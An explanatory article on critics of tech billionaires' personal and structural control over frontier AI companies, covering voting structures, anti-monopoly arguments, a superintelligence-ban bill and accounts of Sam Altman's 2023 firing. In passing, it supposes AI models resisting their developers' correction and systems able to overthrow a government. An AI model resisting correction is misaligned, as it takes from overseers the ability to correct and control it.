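# Critics of tech billionaires' personal control of AI

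## Who controls the leading AI companies, and who objects

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Critics argue that a few unelected executives and investors hold too much power over what these companies do. These critics come from several fields and disagree about where that power comes from. They also disagree about whether it matters much who directs the companies, or whether other people in the same positions would do roughly the same things.

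Much of that disagreement concerns two kinds of power. Personal control is one person's ability to decide what a company does against the wishes of its directors, investors or staff. Structural power comes from a firm's position (its data, computing power, money and political ties) and passes to whoever runs it. If a chief executive retired and sold every share, their personal control would end, but their successor would still have the data centres, the cash and the contacts in Washington. Critics who worry mainly about personal control will want fairer voting rules and boards willing to challenge the chief executive, while those who worry about structural power will expect little from a change of boss and may want the company itself to be smaller or more tightly regulated.

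### How one person comes to control a company

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. If every share carries one vote, a founder needs about half the stock to be safe from dismissal, and few founders still own that much after years of raising money from investors.

Super-voting shares carry several votes each, so a founder can outvote the other owners while holding a minority of the stock. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 87 with one vote each. The founder casts 130 of the 217 votes, about 60%, and wins any ordinary ballot even if every other owner votes the other way. Ten shares would still give the founder a majority, with 100 votes out of 190, but nine would give only 90 out of 181. At ten votes a share, then, a founder needs a little over one eleventh of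 the stock for control.

The founder's advantage shrinks as the company sells new voting shares. If it issued another 43 one-vote shares, the founder would have 130 of 260 votes, exactly half. A founder who wants both new money and control therefore has a reason to issue shares with no votes.

Such arrangements used to be unusual. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with multiple share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This counts against the claim that founder control cheats investors, though companies strong enough to demand such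 terms may have been better investments from the start. In any case, the critics are mostly concerned about people who own no shares.

A second way to control a company is to hold the right to appoint its directors, which doesn't require owning much of it. A charity holds this right at OpenAI and a trust holds it at Anthropic, though other people have put up nearly all the money.

The third route is loyalty. An executive with hardly any votes is still difficult to remove if the staff would quit and the investors would follow. OpenAI is the standard example. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He testified in May 2026 that he still signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune,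 2026). Share registers don't show this kind of power, and it lasts only as long as the threat to leave is believable.

### Who holds the votes in late 2026

Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which now contains xAI, have controlling founders. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, at least on paper.

| Company | Who has the last word | Votes | Share of the stock | Controlling founder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
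| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% | about 13% | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | about 52% together | under 11% together | Yes, if the two agree |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 85.1% before its public offering | about 42%, by some investors' count | Yes |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | appoints every director | 26% in October 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, then seven co-founders | trust elects four of seven directors; co-founders have 50.1% of the general vote | trust none; co-founders roughly 10% together | No single one |

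Zuckerberg's position is close to that of the invented founder. He is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, and he signed its proxy statement, the yearly document for voting shareholders, under those three titles (Meta, 2026). He holds 61% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on an investor network's website. The figure for his ownership comes from RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?* At the 2026 annual meeting, a proposal on the dual-class structure lost with 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% against it, about two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

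Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, no longer run the company but together control its shareholder votes. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, and PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives figures for their combined voting power. Alphabet (2026) listed both men as candidates for its board, alongside the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Neither founder has a majority alone, but together they could replace the whole board, and through it Pichai, without any other shareholder's support.

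Musk has the tightest control of all. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported in May that he held 85.1% of the votes, when SpaceX filed for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. A group of investors had objected to the plan in a letter, which put his share at 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity. The investors also pointed out, Fortune (2026) reported, that only the holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk controls those shares, so "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, confirms that his Class B shares elect a majority of the directors.

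OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a business under it. Its leaders planned to separate the two completely but dropped the idea in May 2025. A restructuring completed on 28 October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, "remains in control". Although the foundation holds only a minority stake, it has the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The American Bazaar reported that the foundation held 26%, while employees, former employees and outside investors held 47%. Microsoft held the remaining share, about 27%, according to The Decoder. These are the October 2025 stakes, and later fundraising may have changed them.

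The attorneys general of California and Delaware had pressed for such terms. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). In safety and security decisions, the directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and the foundation can halt the release of a model. The group still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal.

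The weak point is the foundation's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was virtually identical to the company's board in late 2025, so the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. It added that the foundation's board members largely defer to Altman. Outsiders can't easily check this journalist's judgement, but if it is right, Altman has a good deal of personal control without the votes. At a trial in May 2026 he conceded that he holds an indirect stake in OpenAI, according to Yellow's *Altman Concedes Indirect OpenAI Stake At Federal Trial*. Whatever its size, that stake cannot elect a director, since only the foundation can. Public investors can't test the arrangement yet either, because Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in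 *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its initial public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The buyers got Class A stock with one vote per share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Unlike the founder's bloc in the worked example, it stays at 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic sells. Anthropic therefore warns in the same filing, as Lichtenberg noted, that public shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a ballot.

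The co-founders own comparatively little stock. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would keep the Class F vote after giving it away. If most of them cannot agree, however, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

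The general vote fills only three of the seven seats on the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although one of its choices needs further approval. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body meant to give directors a reason to weigh the public interest against the interests of shareholders. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, is another trustee. On paper, the directors it elects could outvote the founders and dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Investors in Meta and SpaceX have no comparable check on those companies' founders.

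Anthropic's existing trustees choose new ones. They must notify a board committee in advance, and its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. She can sit on it because Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group elects most of the board, from some of its rules on independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk. The same label thus covers a self-appointing committee of outsiders and a single billionaire. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* took much the same view, writing that the trust and the founders' votes both "concentrate long-term control at the top". That seems fair from the position of public shareholders, but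 it overlooks whether anyone has the standing to tell the chief executive no, which is the difference that matters for personal control.

Investors and suppliers can also have a lot of power over an AI company without holding votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, before a small further dilution, and both hold non-voting stock. Google also supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and competes with it. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw financing or what happens if it misses the rent, though he found no sign that any supplier had used those rights as pressure. Axios lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so a company without a controlling founder can still depend on a company that has one.

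### The critics

The executives make the objection themselves, often about one another. According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), Altman argued when OpenAI filed for an IPO in June 2026 that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. A month earlier he had been in court against Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman recalled Musk saying of control over OpenAI that "maybe I should pass it to my children". The quotation comes from Altman's memory, and as Musk's opponent in the case he had good reason to repeat it.

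The outside critics fall roughly into three camps. The first is researchers in AI ethics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who have written about the harm the companies' products do and the motives behind them. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a set of overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The second is the anti-monopoly movement, made up of lawyers, economists and campaigners who argue that concentrated corporate power threatens democracy as well as raising prices. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute is part of this movement, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a similar case about a few dominant firms. The third is investigative journalists such as Karen Hao and Keach Hagey, whose books supply much of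 the evidence about Altman, though Hagey's is a biography rather than a work of advocacy.

Readers new to the subject often confuse AI ethics with AI safety. AI ethics is a tradition of research and advocacy on AI's present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. AI safety is a tradition of research on loss of control over advanced AI and on its catastrophic misuse. If a company sells software for screening job applicants and is also training a much more capable model, an ethics researcher will ask whether the software rejects qualified people because of their race, and what the company paid the workers who labelled its data. A safety researcher will ask whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or resist its developers' attempts to correct it. Some people care about both, but the two traditions have different literatures and a history of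 mutual suspicion.

Critics' differing concerns affect whether they find the companies' safeguards reassuring. OpenAI's foundation can halt a release on safety and security grounds, and Anthropic looks for trustees with expertise in AI safety and national security, among other fields. These measures address safety researchers' fears. They offer much less to critics whose main complaint is biased software or badly paid data workers, and almost nothing to those who think the companies are too big.

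The camps overlap, however. In its 2025 report, AI Now credited as contributors both Gebru, an ethics researcher who blames the beliefs of rich backers, and Lynn, an anti-monopoly campaigner who blames the size of firms.

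## The anti-monopoly argument that power lies with a few firms

The AI Now Institute has made this argument at the greatest length. In 2021 several of its members went to advise Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law. In the institute's report *Confronting tech power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) argued that the core problem with AI is the economic and political power it concentrates in the tech industry, above all in Big Tech (Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft).

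### How a few firms come to dominate AI

Kak and Myers West argue that "there is no AI without Big Tech." They reason that building a large model takes data, chips, data centres and scarce, highly skilled engineers. A handful of companies own or employ most of these, so anyone else who wants to build a large model has to deal with them.

The first of the three advantages they describe is data. A company that already tracks how people behave online has a head start in making AI products for consumers, and it can buy other companies to get their data.

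Computing power matters because it is expensive. Kak and Myers West cited estimates of $20 million in computing costs to train PaLM, a Google language model, and $3 million a month to run ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure was a rough calculation that an academic posted on Twitter. Both figures are far smaller than the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic now pays SpaceX under a single contract. The increase helps Kak and Myers West's argument, since fewer companies can afford the larger bill.

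Most start-ups rent their servers, so Kak and Myers West called them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" and expected them to compete to be bought by one of the giants. A supplier can also punish customers who become rivals. They noted that Microsoft had threatened to restrict access to its Bing search data for customers developing potential competitors to GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time.

The remaining advantage is geopolitical. Politicians who see AI companies as national assets in a race with China will want to help them and hesitate to restrain them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg argued that requiring people's consent for facial recognition risked leaving American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2021 twelve former national security officials warned that antitrust enforcement would help China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to large tech companies. As Kak and Myers West point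 out, China was getting tougher on Alibaba and Tencent at the time, which weakens the argument that competition with China is a reason to leave Google alone.

The firms use profits from this position to buy political influence. Big Tech's spending on US lobbying rose from $34 million in 2020 to $55 million in 2021. Google, Amazon and Qualcomm were among the largest donors to an institute at George Mason University that favours a hands-off approach to antitrust. Tech companies also funded a lobbying group for small businesses, but many of its listed members said they didn't know it was using their names.

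### The case of Eric Schmidt

Kak and Myers West do discuss one individual at some length, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. He chaired a board that advised the Defense Department on technology, whose members included Jeff Bezos, and then a national commission on AI. He later lobbied for a defence bill whose amendments cited the commission's recommendations. Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, paid the salaries of two employees in the White House science office, and the office's lawyers raised "significant" ethical concerns about the payments. More than a dozen of the office's staff had some relationship with Schmidt or had taken his money.

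EPIC, a privacy group, also objected to the commission's membership because it included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defence contracts. A CNBC investigation, which Newsio republished, found that Schmidt had privately invested in an AI start-up five months after his appointment. It found no indication that he had broken the law or any ethics rule, and Congress had wanted industry figures on the commission. Critics of concentrated power can reasonably reply that they object to the arrangement even if it is legal.

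Schmidt's case does not fit the wider argument neatly. Kak and Myers West list it among the ways firms use their capital, but much of the money was Schmidt's own. He had stepped down as Google's chief executive years earlier, and his successors did not inherit his influence. When the commission closed, he co-founded a policy group to continue its work, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was still its chair and main funder. This is one rich man's political influence rather than structural power or personal control of a company, and breaking up Google would not end it.

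His commission did not simply repeat Google's wishes. In its final report, it called the consolidation of the AI industry a "threat" to American competitiveness. Kak and Myers West acknowledge this, but complain that later proposals neglected the concern. One proposal was for a public computing service for researchers, which they think would have ended up renting its machines from Big Tech.

They explain the industry by corporate incentives rather than its leaders' personalities. They write that AI companies want "growth, profit, and rosy market valuations", as all corporations "structurally and necessarily" do. If that is right, a new chief executive at Meta or Google would face the same pressures as the old one and would probably give in to them.

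### Remedies aimed at companies

Kak and Myers West think American enforcers have misused competition law since the 1980s. Under the "consumer welfare standard", enforcers have largely tolerated mergers that don't raise prices. That test works badly for a search engine or social network that charges its users nothing. Kak and Myers West want regulators to act before any abuse occurs by blocking mergers that would add to a firm's data advantage.

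They would also limit the data that companies may collect. This privacy measure would also help competition by removing part of what makes the largest firms hard to challenge. They would ban some uses outright under what they call bright-line rules, which allow no case-by-case exceptions. Their example is software that claims to read workers' emotions.

Elsewhere they would require companies to prove that a product is safe and lawful before selling it, much as makers of food and medicine do. They are skeptical of audits, the usual proposal for AI, because audits leave outsiders to find the harm and have no agreed standards, and because a company can pass one without becoming any less powerful.

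These remedies can conflict. Google can afford a long approval process much more easily than a company with 20 employees can, so the burden of proof might protect the firms that merger control is meant to weaken. Any regulator that adopted the whole programme would have to make approval cheap for small companies or exempt them.

### From firms to "tech oligarchs"

In November 2023 the Open Markets Institute, another Washington group, published *AI in the Public Interest*. Like AI Now, it argues that a handful of companies are using existing monopolies to take control of AI, but it puts more weight on the press and culture. Its list of harms, which beSpacific reprinted, includes the distortion of political debate, the decline of journalism and lower pay for creative work.

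On 15 November the two groups hosted an event where the FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya spoke about vertical integration, the AI Now Institute reported. He meant that big technology companies own or control most of the resources at every stage, from chips and cloud computing to models and apps.

Two days later OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Courtney Radsch and Julia Angwin cared more about big tech's power than about whether he kept his job, though most people saw a fight over one man. Radsch's response, which Open Markets Institute promoted, appeared in The Guardian as "The real story of the OpenAI debacle is the tyranny of big tech". Angwin, who had been on a panel at the event, wrote that the "ultimate coup" would be to take back computing power for the public.

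In a December letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), Open Markets and ten other groups asked the Biden administration to consider structural separation, which would stop a company from both owning a platform and competing on it. A cloud provider, for instance, might have to choose between renting out servers and selling its own models. The letter also raised the idea of public options, which are government-provided alternatives to private services.

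AI Now's language had changed by June 2025. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) wrote of "tech oligarchs", the critics' name for technology billionaires who turn wealth into political power, and accused them of using AI to justify "breaking apart the US federal government". A closing passage described a society "captured by the tech billionaire class", whose members buy newspapers and elections. The report also warned that treating the industry as simply a collection of firms misses key sources of its power.

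This partly revises the 2023 position. Brennan and colleagues treat the oligarchs as a class and say little about how any one of them gained control of a company. Their remedies are still organised labour, strict rules for companies and the break-up of the largest ones.

Other writers focused more on individuals. In *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, an April 2026 cover story for The New Republic, Noah (2026) called the industry's leaders "greedy monopolists". The story ran under an illustration of Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp with demonic lighting. Noah used "monopolist" to describe a person's character, whereas Kak and Myers West had used the idea to describe a company's place in a market.

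### The bill by Sanders and Casar

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both leading progressives, brought the argument to Congress in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The argument's original proponents might not recognise it in this form. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) led with the line that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

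The bill itself belongs mostly to the AI safety tradition. According to its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of overthrowing the government. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The summary includes no antitrust measures and no rules on who may own or control an AI company.

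One part of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill resembles AI Now's programme because it would put the burden of proof on the developer. Advanced systems would need federal approval before release, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the new agency could approve every model Google submitted and leave the company as large as before.

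Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. He also noted that President Trump was resisting calls from Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei for more oversight. Those calls complicate the argument that the industry lobbies against regulation. AI Now offers a possible explanation from an earlier dispute, in which companies responded to campaigns for bans on facial recognition by supporting weaker rules, and Washington state passed a law with Microsoft's support that required audits instead of banning police use. Whether today's executives are doing the same depends on which rules they support once Congress has a bill that could pass.

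### Are the start-ups still barnacles?

Kak and Myers West expected AI start-ups to end up inside Big Tech. As a forecast about ownership, the barnacle comparison was wrong for the two most important companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation still appoints the company's directors, and the public bought about $94 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026.

The anti-monopoly argument is much stronger as a description of who profits. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. If Anthropic does well, two of its largest rivals profit as investors, and Google also profits as a supplier of computing power. Brennan and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. Of four challengers that had looked promising two years earlier, they still listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as key players, and both had Big Tech backers.

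Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers has limits. They include SpaceX, which falls outside AI Now's definition of Big Tech, and a customer with several suppliers can use the competition between them to get better terms. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and Zinner found no sign of suppliers using their contracts as pressure. The evidence supports a weaker thesis than the original: a new company can become a giant without selling itself to an existing one, provided that it pays the owners of data centres enormous sums. Musk is now one of those owners, so the market for computing power has become more competitive, but it is not much less concentrated in the hands of billionaires.

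Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder test of the claim that data and computing power give Big Tech a lasting advantage. If the claim were true, these models should keep falling further behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, which is a short lead given how much the companies ahead have spent.

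Three months is still a substantial lag, though, because models are improving quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of software task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long. Anyone who downloads a model also needs machines to run it, and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Kak and Myers West had warned that open-source projects would still depend on commercial computing. The best American open-weight model, about six months behind by Raschka's count, comes from Amazon. Open weights therefore weaken any monopoly on models, but they do little about the hardware monopoly that AI Now worries about most.

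### If the technology works

*Artificial Power* also called the AI boom a bubble. "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon," Brennan and colleagues wrote. They cited OpenAI's $5 billion loss and said Anthropic had spent $5.6 billion more than it took in.

Companies and individuals have since spent more on AI than they would if they found it useless. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026.

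The bubble claim could still turn out to be partly right, because revenue isn't profit. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs $15 billion a year, and developers must keep paying for new models as old ones fall behind. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion when Brennan and colleagues wrote and at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press (2026), but a bubble would produce high prices too. The claim that there were no profitable uses even on the horizon has failed, however. Amazon and Google already profit from renting out computers to AI companies, and *Artificial Power* itself argued that Big Tech would gain from the data centre boom even if AI disappointed.

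The 2025 report was out of date on AI capability when it appeared. Brennan and colleagues cited a 2022 paper for the claim that AI systems often fail at basic tasks, and a 2018 study of machine translation for the "intractable" problem of invented answers. Both came out before ChatGPT. By November 2026, METR was finding that the best public models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

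Such tests don't cover everything AI Now had in mind. Much of its evidence concerns software that governments and employers use on people who can't refuse it, for example in welfare offices or immigration enforcement. A model that is excellent at programming can still wrongly stop someone's benefits, and that person may have no way to appeal.

Brennan and colleagues at AI Now maintained that their case against the industry was sound "whether or not the technology even works well". This is correct for the argument about power, but AI Now would have done better to argue that the technology works and that this makes its owners dangerous. People don't need to fear depending on a useless product. If AI does much of the work in hospitals, banks and government offices, the few companies that supply it can raise prices, set conditions or cut customers off, and these threats become more serious as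 the models improve.

The case for giving up large-scale AI depends on how useful it is. Brennan and colleagues wanted to reject the industry's current course and build "just not AI". The public would lose little if the products are mostly hype. But if they can do days of skilled work in hours, rejecting them means losing real benefits, and breaking up the suppliers or regulating them like utilities looks more attractive than doing without them.

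### Google and Meta in court

*Artificial Power* counted the government's cases against Google and Meta as "major legal wins". Judges had ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in April 2025 that it held illegal monopolies in parts of online advertising. The Justice Department then asked for remedies including a forced sale of the Chrome browser.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He let Google keep paying Apple and others to feature its products. Mehta cited the rise of generative AI as a reason for restraint, because companies such as OpenAI had begun to compete with Google in a way that no search start-up had managed. AI Now had drawn nearly the opposite lesson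 from the same proceedings. For Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome showed that AI companies could not reach customers without Big Tech's help.

No judge had ruled on the Meta case when *Artificial Power* came out. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg decided against the FTC, which had wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, and Boasberg held that the agency had failed to do so, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The government appealed both decisions in early 2026.

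These rulings suggest that antitrust law is a slow way to reduce Big Tech's power, though they don't prove that Big Tech has none. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over deals from 2012 and 2014. By the time of the ruling, the social network market had changed enough to defeat the case, and AI markets change faster.

### Breaking up a company or changing its votes

Even a successful break-up would do little to reduce personal control. If a court had made Alphabet spin off Chrome, Alphabet's shareholders would normally have received stock in the new company. If that company had copied Alphabet's share classes, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would have controlled both companies. Selling Chrome to an outsider would have avoided this, but the buyer could easily have been another company with a dominant founder.

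Limiting super-voting shares has the opposite weakness. If Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta's stock carried only 13% of the votes, the other shareholders could replace the board and the board could replace him, but Meta would keep all its data and data centres. Control would pass mostly to investors who want growth and profit, and Kak and Myers West see those aims as the source of the problem. Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet it still made the threat over Bing's data.

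Voting rights matter to one part of AI Now's programme. Kak and Myers West hope that shareholders will press companies to behave better, and they note that Apple's shareholders approved a civil rights audit against the company's advice. In 2018, Google employee Irene Knapp presented a proposal to tie executives' pay to diversity targets, but it lost. Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, so no such proposal can pass unless at least one of them supports it.

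## What two books on Sam Altman show about one executive's power

Sam Altman had no block of votes like Page and Brin's when OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, yet he was running the company again within days. Two books published in May 2025 describe how that happened. *The Optimist*, by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, is a biography of Altman. *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, is a critique of the AI industry that focuses on OpenAI.

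Altman spoke to Hagey, while OpenAI did not take part in Hao's book. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* reports that Hagey's account of the firing draws on dozens of interviews with insiders. Despite the difference in access, Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book and often added to it.

That agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence against Altman came from one person, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Two reporters who learn of the same screenshots do not have independent evidence.

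### The evidence against Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all sat on it. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI.

Some of the outside directors' complaints concerned a safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. They were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund,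 although he said he didn't benefit from it. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board of directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought another incident alone was enough to justify the firing. Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of it, but McCauley had not said that. If Hagey is right, Altman used a false statement to influence who would supervise him.

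Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows that he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". By Mowshowitz's count, the board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman, so Sutskever and the three outside directors had to wait because they were one vote short of a majority. Three of Altman's allies then left and nobody replaced them, which gave the same four people a majority on a board of six.

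The outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

Sutskever had checked very little of it. One section accused Altman of telling Murati that the company lawyer Jason Kwon had exempted the GPT-4 Turbo model from safety board review. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this. In 2025 he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He also repeated Murati's story that Altman had lost his previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard it from another OpenAI executive, whom Sutskever didn't contact either. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance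 of firsthand knowledge".

Murati may still have been right. Hagey's reporting supports her on GPT-4 Turbo, because Kwon denied saying what Altman attributed to him. But that reporting came more than a year after the board needed the information.

### Five days in November

The directors voted on 16 November and dismissed Altman by video call the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

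The directors made Murati interim chief executive without telling even her why they had fired Altman. Mowshowitz, drawing on Hagey's reporting, argues that they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. But their silence also made her job harder, because she had to lead a company full of angry people with no explanation to give them. She and other executives soon gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would leave otherwise.

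Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner answering that this would be consistent with the mission. A charity's director can defend that answer, because OpenAI's charter put humanity's benefit ahead of the company's survival, but it was unlikely to persuade employees.

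Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday about 700 OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to quit, Fortune (2023) reported. Murati and Sutskever also signed it. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer the firing. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way, which was still a serious misjudgement.

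The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. But Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024.

Both Hagey and Hao trace the push to remove Altman to Murati and Sutskever, who worked with him every day. They reject the theory, popular at the time, that outside directors worried about AI safety had staged a coup.

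### A persuasive man in an unstable company

Hagey portrays Altman as a dealmaker so persuasive that the people supposed to supervise him couldn't restrain him. She finds the same pattern early in his career at Loopt, the location-sharing start-up he ran in his twenties. Senior managers there complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and about a dozen later asked for him to be replaced. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* also mentions a narrow escape in 2009, when Altman faced allegations of helping former colleagues illegally copy a competitor's code. Powerful people kept backing him anyway. Peter Thiel told Hagey that "we should treat him as more of a messiah figure", a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of the book.

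Hagey also blames OpenAI's structure. She regards a nonprofit board over a for-profit company as unstable, and the events of November 2023 are good evidence for her view. The directors owed their loyalty to a mission, while the employees and investors expected a financial return. The directors could legally ignore that expectation, but they couldn't run the company without the employees and investors. A more truthful chief executive might have avoided this crisis without resolving the underlying conflict.

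Hao is harder on Altman than Hagey is. She writes that he manipulated and lied to people so habitually that he sometimes didn't seem to believe what he was saying. The two authors differ most over the agreements OpenAI made departing employees sign, under which they could lose their equity if they criticized the company. Transformer complained that Hagey lets Altman have the last word on this, and praised Hao for treating it as another case of lying.

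### Hao's comparison with empires

In *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that AI companies work like colonial empires, and she compares the two on four points. She writes at the start, "This is not a corporate book" (quoted in RealClearBooks' *The True Threat of OpenAI*, 2025).

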